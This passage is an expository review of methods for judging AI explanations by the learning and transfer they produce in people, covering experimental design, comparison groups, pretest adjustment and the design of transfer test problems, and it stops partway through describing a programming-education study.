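# Measuring AI explanations by the human transfer learning they produce

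## Why judge an explanation by what people can do afterwards

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A system that screens loan applications or reads medical scans may come with explanations of its answers, and chatbots write explanations on request. One way to tell good explanations from bad ones is to test the people who read them. Researchers have people study an explanation, then take away both the explanation and the AI and give them new problems to solve. If these people do better than similar people who never saw the explanation, it taught them something.

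*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the problem with judging an explanation by asking readers what they thought of it, although asking them is simpler than testing what they can do afterwards. Participants decided when imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. Filing later brings a bigger monthly payment but fewer years of payments, so the best age depends on how long the person will live and, for couples, on how the two pensions interact. After each practice scenario, every participant saw the best filing age, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation from an AI agent. For a single person who should wait until 70, one group read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Another group read that this person "has a long lifespan, so they should file later" and collect larger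 monthly payments.

Both texts accompany the same correct answer. The text about benefits in the long run only restates that answer, and Shymanski and colleagues call such texts placebic, after the placebo. The text about lifespan contains a reason that a reader can apply to the next case. The two kinds of text differ more in harder scenarios. For one married couple, the informative text added that spousal benefits stop growing at 67, so the spouse with the smaller pension gains nothing by waiting longer. The placebic text only listed the factors that matter.

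Participants then worked through ten new scenarios without help, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy. The two groups were equally satisfied with the agent, but the people who had read reasons chose better filing ages on the new scenarios than those who had read restatements, a difference that measuring satisfaction alone would not have revealed.

### Learning, assistance and the feeling of understanding

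Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) concede in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". In the broad sense common in this field, an explanation is anything that accompanies an AI's answer and is meant to show why the answer holds or how the system reached it. It can be a sentence, a worked solution, a set of rules or a highlighted patch of an image.

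Learning is a change in what a person knows or can do that outlasts the lesson. The change may not have to last long. In the Social Security experiment, the test came straight after the practice. Transfer is using what was learned from one set of problems on different problems. It is near transfer if the new problems differ only a little, as when the next couple has different lifespans and pensions, and far transfer if they differ a lot. Perceived understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understood, which researchers collect with survey statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better."

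Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI's answer or explanation is still in view. It is easy to mistake for evidence of learning, because both come out as a percentage of right answers. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, keep the two apart by writing down whose performance counts. For an explanation ξ whose purpose is to teach, their score is

E[φ(H⁺)], where H⁺ = Teach(H | AI, ξ).

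H is the person before the lesson, H⁺ is the same person after it, φ is a measure such as a quiz mark, and E is the average over many people and AI systems. If an explanation is meant to support joint decisions, its score is E[φ(HAI⁺)], where HAI⁺ is the human and the AI working as a team. The same explanation can score well on one formula and badly on the other. For example, a driver who follows a satnav reaches the right address every time but may still be unable to find the way alone a week later.

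Whether people need to be able to do the task without the AI depends on how the AI is used. If it will always be available and is nearly always right, good joint decisions may be enough. Unaided skill becomes important when the AI may be absent, or when it has found a rule that people want to know for themselves. It also matters to anyone who has to catch the AI's mistakes, because that is hard to do without some independent grasp of the task.

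### Learning the task and learning the AI

An explanation may teach people about the task, such as how to pick a filing age or diagnose a fault in an electrical circuit. It may also teach them about the AI, so that they can predict what this particular model will answer next, rightly or wrongly.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express the distinction mathematically. The task decision boundary, *f*, is the function that takes each case to its true answer, and the model decision boundary, *g*, is the function that takes each case to the model's answer. They call these functions boundaries because in a yes-or-no problem each amounts to a line that divides the yes cases from the no cases. The model error, *z*(X), is 1 when *f*(X) ≠ *g*(X) and 0 otherwise. A person has an approximate version of each function in mind, which researchers cannot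 observe directly and can only test by asking questions and scoring the answers. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 user studies, and every quantitative behavioural measure of understanding they knew of related to *f*, *g* or *z*.

Questions about the task and questions about the AI differ in what counts as the correct answer. Suppose a participant sees the profile of a criminal defendant. "Will this person reoffend within two years?" is a question about the task, and the correct answer is what really happened. "What will the model predict?" is a question about the AI, and the correct answer is the model's output, even if the model is wrong. Simulatability is how well a person can answer this second kind of question about inputs they have not seen before. When the model is right, both questions have the same answer, so a test can show which of the two a person has learned to answer only if it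 includes cases the model gets wrong.

People want different things from the same system. A doctor mostly wants to understand the disease, so *f* matters most. A rejected loan applicant may care more about *g*, because the model made the decision, and about *z*, because an error would be grounds for appeal. An auditor has to know whether the model's behaviour and its errors comply with the law.

Most explanation methods draw on the model itself, so they primarily describe *g*. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that such explanations can improve a person's understanding of the model, but can improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors only if we assume something about what the person already knows. For example, a doctor can use an explanation to notice that a model relied on the wrong part of a scan only if they already know where the prostate lies.

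Their argument concerns people who decide cases with a machine's help, and teaching a novice can work differently. If there are independent grounds for thinking the model accurate, *f* and *g* nearly coincide, and a novice who learns the model's rule will get most problems right but will also learn the model's mistakes. This kind of teaching therefore requires checking the AI's accuracy before considering how well the explanation reads.

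### Other ways to grade an explanation

Testing people afterwards is slow and costs money, and most evaluations use something else.

Reader ratings are the easiest measure involving people to collect. They record satisfaction or perceived understanding, but not whether readers can do anything with the content. Readers also can't always judge an explanation's quality. Knight and Kennedy (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, describe explanations in language-learning software that look helpful but contain flaws that learners, and even teachers, struggle to detect. Liking a tool is also different from choosing to use it. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) distinguishes between whether a tool supports learning, how learners experience it and whether they use it voluntarily.

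Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's workings should meet scientific standards by being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of what the model does. Neither faithfulness nor these standards measure whether a reader can follow the explanation. A complete record of a large model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would teach nobody anything. Faithfulness also matters more when the goal is to predict the AI than when it is to learn the task. An unfaithful explanation is a poor guide to what the AI will do next, but it may still teach the task well, just as a textbook proof can be instructive even if the mathematician first found the result another way.

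Chen and colleagues report that the accuracy of the human and AI together is the most widely used measure of understanding in decision-making studies. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, likewise stressed evaluating the combined system and not only the AI or the user separately. Combined accuracy measures how well people perform with the AI's help, but not what they could do alone. Someone who copies a good AI without reading the explanation will still score well.

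LLM judges are large language models that rate the quality of explanations. They can rate thousands in an afternoon, but they don't measure how an explanation affects an actual learner. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two explanations of how to choose which point to test first when looking for the one faulty gate in a circuit. Experts explained in a few sentences that each possible test splits the suspect gates into two groups, and that the learner should pick the test whose smaller group is largest. A pipeline of language models took most of a page to explain the same rule, with four named strategies (one is "Circuit Divider") and a five-step procedure for applying them. The judges' criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, which all favour the longer version. Ai and colleagues point out that the criteria didn't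 penalise giving a learner more to take in than the task requires.

### Michie's three grades of machine learning

The idea of judging a machine by what it can teach predates the current interest in explainable AI. In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie divided machine learning into three grades. Weak machine learning improves its predictions as it gets more data. Strong machine learning also expresses what it has learned as symbolic rules that a person could read. Ultra-strong machine learning must also teach those rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has studied only the training data.

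That last comparison is demanding because people can find patterns in examples without help. A machine does not qualify if its rules help people no more than the raw examples would, however clear the rules look.

For a long time, hardly anyone judged explanations by what people could do afterwards. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain that the definitions of machine learning that took hold in the 1990s kept only predictive accuracy because it was easy to measure, unlike comprehensibility. They see this as one reason statistical methods won out over methods that produce readable rules. To make comprehensibility measurable in experiments, they defined it, essentially, as the average accuracy people reach on new cases after studying a rule briefly and then working "without further sight" of it.

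Muggleton and colleagues base such a test on school reading-comprehension exercises, but readers answer questions about a short logic program instead of a passage. One example defines a relation *p*, whose name gives no hint of its meaning. *p* holds between X and Y if *p1* holds between X and some Z and between Z and Y, and *p1* holds between two people if the first is the second's father or mother. The reader is told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and is asked whether *p* holds between John and Harry. It does, and a reader who has grasped that *p* means "grandparent" can answer the same question about any family.

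The condition "without further sight" is important, and accounts of Michie's scheme differ on it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes the ultra-strong grade as a rise in "joint performance", which a person could achieve while still consulting the machine's rules. Under the definition that Muggleton and colleagues adopted, people answer the questions without access to the rules, so they must rely on what they retained. The trials that followed score a machine this way, by comparing people who studied its output with people who studied only the examples.

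*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, places most modern machine learning in Michie's weak grade, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Language models are harder to place because they give reasons in words for almost any answer, which looks like the strong grade, but those words need not state the rule that actually produced the answer. Only a trial with learners can show whether the words also teach anybody.

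### Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing almost thirty years after Michie, complained that the evaluation of interpretability still rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They proposed three levels of evaluation, and much of the later literature uses their names for these levels.

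Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. It is the most expensive of the three levels and gives the most direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by humans are an important baseline at this level. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out how to change the input to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead measures a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses.

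These levels sort studies by how realistic they are and don't separate measures of learning from measures of assisted performance. One of their examples of application-grounded evaluation is a system that gives hints on homework, which researchers judge by how well students do on a later test, so it measures learning. A study in which a doctor makes a diagnosis with the explanation still on the screen sits at the same level but measures assisted performance. It is unclear which of the two the prediction task at the human-grounded level measures, since in their description the participant receives the explanation along with the input. Michie's criterion resolves this because it specifies a learner and a comparison with someone who had only the data.

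Functionally-grounded measures substitute for experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once such experiments have validated the kind of model in question. Researchers have often skipped that validation. Kenny and colleagues give the example of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the AI to decide otherwise. Designers often optimise these to change as few features as possible, on the theory that a short list of changes is useful, but the recipient often cannot act on the resulting advice or does not care to follow it.

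## The score: comparing people who studied the explanation with people who did not

Michie asked whether a machine's rules make people better at a task than the raw data would. Measuring this requires an experiment with at least two groups of learners, and the meaning of the resulting score depends on how the experiment is designed.

### The procedure

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The nine squares become nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource. The researchers disguised the game because many adults already play noughts and crosses too well to improve much.

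In a pretest, each participant tried to choose the best move in 15 positions. The researchers split participants into two groups at random. Both groups then trained on nine positions, each time picking one of two moves and finding out which was right. One group also saw words and pictures, based on rules the machine had learned, that explained why one move won and the other didn't. Finally, everyone chose moves without explanations in 15 rotated and flipped versions of the pretest positions.

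The pretest measures people's skill at the start. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience. People take the final test without the AI or its explanation, so that it measures what they learned rather than how well they perform with help. The test uses new problems so that people can't succeed by remembering answers.

A strict version of the procedure also gives both groups the same fixed study time. Otherwise, if one group reads for ten minutes and the other for four, the difference in their scores includes the effect of six more minutes of study. The definition that Muggleton and colleagues proposed specifies only "brief study", and they measured the time people spent inspecting a program separately. When the time is fixed, people who read the explanation have less time for the examples and other material. The comparison is still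 fair if learners' time really is limited.

### The formula

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, write the score as

Eₑₓ(D, H, M(E)) = τₑₓ(D, H₂, M(E)) − τₕ(D, H₁, E).

D is the task, written as a function that maps each case to its right answer. E is a set of examples, each a case with its right answer. M is the machine, and M(E) is what it produces after learning from those examples, such as a set of rules or a text based on them. H is the population of learners, and H₁ and H₂ are two groups drawn from it at random, with nobody in both.

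τₕ and τₑₓ are average scores on new cases. τₕ is for H₁, whose members briefly studied the examples and then worked without seeing them again. τₑₓ is for H₂, whose members did the same with the machine's explanation. The explanation's effect, Eₑₓ, is the difference between the two averages.

The score on each problem can include partial credit. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people arranged fruits by weight using a balance scale, and the researchers scored them by how closely their order matched the correct one. Someone who put one fruit out of place in a row of six could get 0.657 out of 1.

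### An invented example

Consider a made-up example in which an AI has learned to diagnose faults in household boilers. Novices take a pretest, and researchers randomly assign them to three groups, each with fifteen minutes to study. The first group tries a few practice faults and sees only the right answer to each. The second studies a large set of past faults with their diagnoses, the same cases the AI learned from. The third studies those cases along with the AI's explanation of how to tell the faults apart. Everyone then diagnoses new faults alone.

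| What the group studied | Pretest | Transfer test | Explanation group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 40% | 45% | 15 points |
| Examples only | 40% | 52% | 8 points |
| Examples and explanation | 40% | 60% | |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 20 points. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by it puts results from different tests on a common scale. The explanation's score is then 0.75 standard deviations against the answers-only group and 0.4 against the examples-only group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the explanation group does better than about 77% of the answers-only group and about 66% of the examples-only group.

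Both scores are correct, but they use different comparison groups. The explanation group beat the answers-only group by 15 points, but 7 of those points can't be credited to the explanation, because the examples-only group gained them without it. The formula above compares the explanation group with the examples-only group, so it gives 8.

### Choosing the comparison group

Comparing people who studied the explanation with people who saw only the answers removes the effects of taking the pretest, practising and finding out what was right. Shymanski and colleagues included an answers-only group in the Social Security experiment. On the final test, that group's average error per choice was 2.87, compared with 2.52 for people who had read reasons, so the explanation reduced the error by 0.35.

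A stricter test of an explanation's wording compares its readers with people who read a text of equal length with no usable content. This removes the effects of reading anything at all, such as spending longer on each case or feeling that a reason has been given. In the Social Security experiment, people who read restatements had an average error of 3.05, so the benefit of reading reasons was 0.53 when measured against them. That is larger than the benefit measured against people who read no text, which points to a weakness of filler. If filler distracts or bores people, it makes the real explanation look better. A trial with both comparison groups can show whether this has happened.

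Comparing learners who get the explanation with learners who get only examples removes what they could have worked out for themselves, as Michie's criterion requires. The comparison works only if both groups otherwise get the same examples and feedback. In the fruit-sorting trial, Ai and colleagues gave the comparison group the same training screens but left the explanation boxes blank. In their 2025 trial, which used the circuit-testing task, the groups were less closely matched because people who read explanations also saw highlights in their visual feedback that the self-taught group did not. Any advantage could therefore have come from the text, the highlights or both.

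Comparing an AI's explanation with an expert's shows how it measures up to good human teaching, so a score of zero may mean that the AI's explanation is excellent. A score of zero against examples means that it added nothing measurable. An expert group also helps researchers interpret a failure. In the 2025 trial, 40 people learned from examples, 62 from explanations written by language models and 42 from short explanations by experts, and the overall analysis found no significant differences. Among people who had done well on their first circuit problem, however, the experts' explanations worked better than both the examples and the language models' explanations. This result comes from an exploratory analysis that split the sample, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that the strategy could be taught to some people and that the language models' explanations failed to teach it.

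Kenny and colleagues point out that if the control condition in a study of AI advice includes neither the AI's prediction nor its explanation, the comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers need a condition with the prediction alone.

Classroom research on ChatGPT shows how comparisons between groups can mislead. Two 2025 meta-analyses of dozens of experiments put its benefit at 0.70 and 0.87 standard deviations, though the second has since been withdrawn over discrepancies. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked whether the groups in the individual experiments had the same teaching methods, practice for the test and study time. Many experiments changed something else along with ChatGPT, and many reports left out the details needed to tell. For example, if one group can look things up in ChatGPT while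 solving problems and the other has no help, a difference might come from ChatGPT or simply from having help. In some experiments students could still use ChatGPT during the final test, and Lawson and colleagues did not count those results as learning. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, likewise conclude that researchers cannot yet confidently credit the gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled figures may be too high or too low.

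### Adjusting for the pretest

Random assignment makes groups equal on average over many trials, but in any single trial one group can start ahead by luck. Suppose the explanation group in the boiler example had scored 44% on the pretest and the examples-only group 40%, with final scores of 60% and 52% as before. Some of the 8-point lead is then a head start. The usual correction, analysis of covariance, estimates how much:

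adjusted difference = (Y₂ − Y₁) − b(X₂ − X₁).

Y₂ and Y₁ are the average final test scores of the explanation group and the comparison group, and X₂ and X₁ are their average pretest scores. The slope b is the number of extra points on the final test that go with one extra point on the pretest, among people in the same group. If b is 0.5, the adjusted difference is 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6 points.

A simpler approach is to subtract each person's pretest score from their final score and compare the gains. This is the same as setting b to 1, and here it gives a difference of only 4 points. It usually corrects too much, because a pretest score is partly luck. Someone who guessed three answers correctly on the pretest may not guess three correctly again, so part of a head start tends to disappear by the final test. For the same reason, people who did unusually badly on a pretest tend to improve on the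 next test even if nobody teaches them anything.

A gain is even more misleading when there is no comparison group. In the invented table, scores rose by 20 points in the explanation group, but they also rose by 5 among people who saw only answers and by 12 among people who saw only examples. When groups start level, as they do in that table, the plain difference, the adjusted difference and the difference in gains all agree. Adjusting still helps because it accounts for some of the variation between people, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

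The baseline must also be measured before any teaching. Shymanski and colleagues report average errors during practice of 2.95 for people who read reasons and 3.23 for people who saw only the answers. Compared with those practice errors, the two groups improved by 0.43 and 0.36, so the explanation's advantage shrinks from 0.35 to 0.07. But the practice scenarios were also the lessons, so participants may have started learning from the reasons before practice ended. Subtracting practice errors would then remove much of the effect the experiment was designed to measure. The practice errors also can't rule out that the group who read reasons was better from the start.

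Sometimes a pretest on the task would spoil the experiment. The fruit-sorting trial partly tested whether people learn to sort better after learning to merge two ordered rows, and a pretest on either skill would have interfered with the order of teaching. Ai and colleagues gave everyone eight minutes of abstract puzzles instead, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing. General puzzles avoid the interference, but they will usually predict the final score less well than a test of the task itself, so they correct less for any difference in ability between the groups at the start.

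### What a score depends on

The score can change with the task, the population, the explanation, the study time and the test problems. The formula includes the first three explicitly, but it specifies the study time only as "brief" and treats the test problems as a random sample of the task.

The board-game trial shows how much the score depends on the choice of test problems. In its main sample of 58 people from a crowdsourcing website, explanations improved performance on positions that could be won in two moves and made no detectable difference on positions that could be won in one. On positions that took three moves, performance fell after people studied the explanations. A single average over all the test positions would have hidden this pattern.

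The choice of participants matters just as much. When Ai and colleagues tested ordinary noughts and crosses, they found no consistent effect among British undergraduates, German middle-school pupils or online workers. They attributed this to the adults already knowing the game, and to the pupils having limited attention and more information than they could take in.

Researchers also shape the population when they choose whom to analyse. In both the board-game and fruit-sorting trials, they kept only people whose pretest scores were within one standard deviation of the average, which left 79 of 124 people in the sorting trial. This excludes experts and people who are struggling with the interface, but it means the result describes middling learners. Trimming can also inflate a standardised score, because the lead is divided by the standard deviation, which is smaller when people are similar.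 If trimming the boiler sample cut the standard deviation from 20 points to 10, the standardised score for the same 8-point lead would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 although nobody had learned more.

A score therefore needs its conditions stated with it so that someone else can check the result. For example, instead of reporting only that an explanation scores 0.4, researchers could report that novices who studied it for fifteen minutes diagnosed 8 percentage points more of the new faults than novices who studied only examples.

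### Scores below zero

Ai and colleagues call an explanation harmful if its score is negative, meaning that people would have done better without it. Those people may still know more than when they started. If the explanation group in the boiler example had finished at 48%, it would have improved by 8 points and still scored −4 against the examples-only group.

In the board game, the rule for winning in three moves requires a player to make one pair, look past the opponent's reply and reach a position where the two-move rule applies. Ai and colleagues think people remembered only part of this rule. When participants described their strategies in writing, very few mentioned more than two of its conditions. People who remember only part of a rule can do worse than they would with a method they worked out themselves, because they drop their own method without having a complete replacement.

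An explanation can also lower scores by taking up time that would be better spent on examples, or by teaching people a wrong rule. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, so researchers also need written answers or records of people's moves.

A small negative score may also be due to chance. Ai and colleagues classify an effect as beneficial or harmful only if the difference between the groups is statistically significant. A result that isn't significant doesn't establish that the explanation had no effect. In the boiler example, a trial with twenty people per group would usually miss a true difference of 8 points.

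### Explanations that guide a single action

Many explanations are meant to help someone act rather than to teach them. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* that when people explain how to find a building or assemble furniture, the main aim is often "immediate action guidance". On their view, such an explanation is good if it helps the listener act well now.

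The researchers tested this with treasure hunts on 24 maps. Fifty people who could see a whole map wrote messages to help a partner who could see only their own surroundings. The researchers used a computer model of a listener to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map, and 150 new participants then searched with one message per map. Their paths were about 7.7 steps shorter than those of people who had no message, and each step up in message quality shortened them by about another 3.7 steps. The people without messages were recruited separately for another experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to search with or without a message. The comparison between good and bad messages is more reliable because every participant received good, medium and bad messages.

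A transfer test would be unfair to messages that give directions for a particular map. "Go up twice, then head for the top-left corner" may be perfect on one map and useless on the next, so the best message in the collection could score zero. These messages can still be tested by comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't, but the first group keeps the explanation during the test, so the result measures assisted performance.

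*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar choice for repeated decisions. In its experiment, 1,277 people judged whether texts came from a human or an AI. Most saw an explanation beside each text, while one group saw only the text. This design suits a tool that will always show its explanations, but it can't measure whether people became better at spotting AI-written text without explanations.

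The transfer score is also the wrong measure for a notice that tells a rejected applicant how to appeal. That notice should be judged by whether the appeal addresses the real grounds for refusal. Nor does the score suit a technical record for an auditor, who needs the record to be faithful.

Some explanations have to guide an immediate action and also teach. A list of buttons to press may restore a router's connection faster than an explanation of what went wrong, but the explanation may be more useful if the owner must deal with the next fault alone. Finding out requires a second test with a different fault and no instructions.

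## The test: new problems that show whether something was understood

The next router fault tests what the owner understood only if it is neither too similar to the last one nor too different. If the same buttons fix it, an owner who memorised them will succeed without knowing why they work. If the two faults have nothing in common, even a perfect explanation of the first could not have helped. The test writer has to decide what a new problem should share with the explained one and what should differ.

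*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested whether practising one task improves performance on similar tasks. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Practice made them better at judging areas, but all but one of them improved more on shapes like the practised ones than on other shapes.

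Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another "only where identical elements are concerned". An element could be an idea or a habit. For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge a triangle's area by comparing it with that rectangle, and someone who has noticed that they guess too low can correct for that when judging any shape.

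A test of an explanation should therefore use problems that share its reason but not its conclusion.

### The radiation problem

People can also know a reason and fail to use it. The best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

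Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive at the same time. When Gick and Holyoak told people that the story might help and let them reread it, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of people who read no story.

In a later experiment, 27 people memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones and then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved it, compared with only 3 of the 15 who were not told. Both groups had recalled the general's story about equally well, so the people who failed had not forgotten it. Most of them said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem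 solving and prospective memory*, later replicated the effect of the hint.

A review for biology teachers, *Transfer*, separates three steps: recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. A wrong answer to a new problem could come from a failure at any of them. Researchers can learn more by posing the problem twice, first without a hint and then with one. In Gick and Holyoak's last experiment, 43% of people who read the story solved the problem before the hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. The final figure is a better measure of whether people understood an explanation, though the figure before the hint is a better guide to what they will do with it in daily life.

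### Surface and structure

In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had people read two stories with the same solution, one about soldiers and one about firefighters surrounding a blaze, and describe what the stories had in common. They reported that these people did better on a new problem, and suggested that comparing the stories had helped them form a general idea of converging forces.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, distinguished two ways problems can resemble each other. Problems can share surface features, such as whether the target is a fortress or a tumour, which don't affect whether the solution works. They can also share structural features that do affect it, such as the fact that one strong force would damage whatever surrounds the target.

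Their participants read about a physics laboratory that repairs the filament inside a sealed lightbulb by aiming several weak beams at it. The beams were lasers, which resemble the doctor's rays, in some versions and ultrasound in others. In some versions a strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would harm the patient. In others the glass was not at risk, and the laboratory used several machines only because none was strong enough alone. Everyone then tried the radiation problem.

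| Story | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before people got the hint that the story was relevant, swapping lasers for ultrasound reduced transfer about as much as changing the reason for using several beams, a structural difference. After the hint, the type of beam no longer mattered, but the structural difference still did.

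If a test problem looks like the lesson, people may retrieve the right method because of the resemblance. If it looks very different, they may miss a method they could have used. How different a problem looks also depends on the reader. *Transfer* describes research in which physics experts sorted problems by the principle needed to solve them, while novices sorted them by superficial details. Whoever writes a test is usually an expert, and may see an obvious resemblance where a novice sees none.

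### Nine ways for a test to be far from the lesson

Transfer described as "near" or "far" can vary in many ways. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges", and describe nine dimensions on which studies of transfer differ. The examples in this table are for someone who has read an explanation of a router fault.

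| Dimension | What can vary |
|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed series of steps, or a general principle |
| Performance change | Greater speed, greater accuracy or a better choice of method |
| Memory demands | Carrying out a method on request, or having to recall it and recognise that it fits |
| Knowledge domain | Another router fault, or a fault in a boiler |
| Physical context | The room where the person studied, or their home |
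| Temporal context | Minutes later, or months later |
| Functional context | An exercise in a study, or a real repair |
| Social context | Working alone, or with other people |
| Modality | Answering in writing, or handling the equipment |

Learned skill, performance change and memory demands concern what people transfer, and the other six dimensions concern where and when they transfer it. The radiation experiments tested far transfer in knowledge domain, from warfare to medicine, but near transfer in time and place. The rotated board positions in the disguised noughts-and-crosses trial tested near transfer on almost every dimension. A claim that an explanation "produced far transfer" is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which dimensions they changed.

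### A ladder of test problems

Suppose an AI explains how to find a fault in a cable that carries power through 16 joints in a row. Exactly one joint has failed, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A technician can check for power between any two neighbouring joints and wants to find the fault in as few checks as possible on average. The AI recommends checking between joints 8 and 9 first. If there is power there, the first eight joints are fine, and if there isn't, one of them has failed. Either result rules out half the joints, whereas a check near one end would usually rule out only a few.

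Someone could remember "between 8 and 9" or "check the middle" without understanding any of this. Those memories are less useful for solving the following invented problems.

| What changes | Test problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The cable has 24 joints, and an earlier check found power between joints 8 and 9. Where should the next check go? | Between joints 16 and 17 |
| Setting | One of 16 jars of sauce is contaminated, each with equal probability. A laboratory can test a mixture of samples from as many jars as it likes. How many should go into the first mixture? | 8 |
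| Whether the rule applies | The cable has 16 joints, but joint 1 causes nine faults out of ten. Where should the first check go? | Between joints 1 and 2 |
| Information given | A branching cable has 16 joints and three test sockets, and nobody knows which joints feed which socket. Which socket should the technician try first? | Not enough information |

In the problem with new numbers, someone who remembers only "check the middle" will choose the middle of the whole cable, between joints 12 and 13. To answer correctly, they must work out which joints could still be faulty and choose the middle of those. A correct answer is evidence that the person learned a procedure, though they may not know why it works.

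Jars of sauce have no middle, so anyone who solves that problem by using the lesson understands that halving the suspects works beyond cables. A wrong answer is weaker evidence about understanding, because the person may not have connected the jars with the cable. Repeating the problem with a hint would help show whether they hadn't understood the idea or had only missed the connection.

The answer from the lesson is wrong when joint 1 causes most of the faults. Halving the number of joints works only if all of them are equally likely to have failed, and a person who understood the explanation can see that this condition no longer holds. People who never read the explanation may also do well here, since common sense points to joint 1. If they do better than those who read it, the readers learned a rule from the explanation but not when it applies. A test with only problems where the rule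 works would not detect this harm.

A correct answer to the problem with missing information suggests that the person knows which facts the method needs. But someone who picks "not enough information" whenever a question looks odd will also get it right. The test therefore needs matching problems that look just as odd but include the wiring. For the same reason, it should mix problems where the rule fails with problems where it works.

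As in the board-game trial, a single average would hide such differences, so researchers should report results for each type of problem separately. They need several problems of each type, because a single correct answer can easily be a lucky guess.

### A calculus experiment with missing information

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, used problems with missing information in an experiment with 92 adults learning introductory calculus online. Everyone practised for 60 minutes. One group only solved problems. A second group also chose the reason for each answer from a menu, and a third wrote the reason in their own words and received feedback from a language model. The experiment tested self-explanation as a way of studying, not the quality of an AI's explanation, but its results show how much the choice of test matters.

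The groups did not differ significantly on the ordinary post-test. People who only solved problems averaged 84.6% after about 59 practice problems, and people who wrote reasons averaged 85.2% after only about 17.

In some transfer problems, participants had to decide whether a function was differentiable at a point, which roughly means that its graph has a single well-defined slope there. Some of these problems were missing the information about the slope. Participants chose "Yes", "No" or "Not enough information" and then explained their choice. On these problems, people who had practised writing reasons scored 11.9 percentage points higher on their explanations than people who had only solved problems. Their choices were also 9.3 points more accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

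The writers may have understood the limits of the method better, but the multiple-choice answers may have been too crude to detect it. Each version of the test had only two problems with missing information, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. Alternatively, the writers may have become better at writing explanations. They had spent an hour having theirs corrected by a language model, and a language model also graded the final ones. The statistical evidence for the 11.9-point difference is also modest. The paper reports a p-value of 0.030, but its test statistic implies about 0.04, and no other transfer measure differed significantly between the groups. The experiment is some evidence that writing explanations helped people express their reasoning, and much weaker evidence that it helped them reach the right answer.

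### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can also be uninformative because nearly everyone passes it. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 971 first-year students read explanations of short programs that used recursion, a technique in which a function calls itself. Some students saw three general explanations by a language model. Others saw three that focused respectively on what the code did, the concept behind it and the code's goal.

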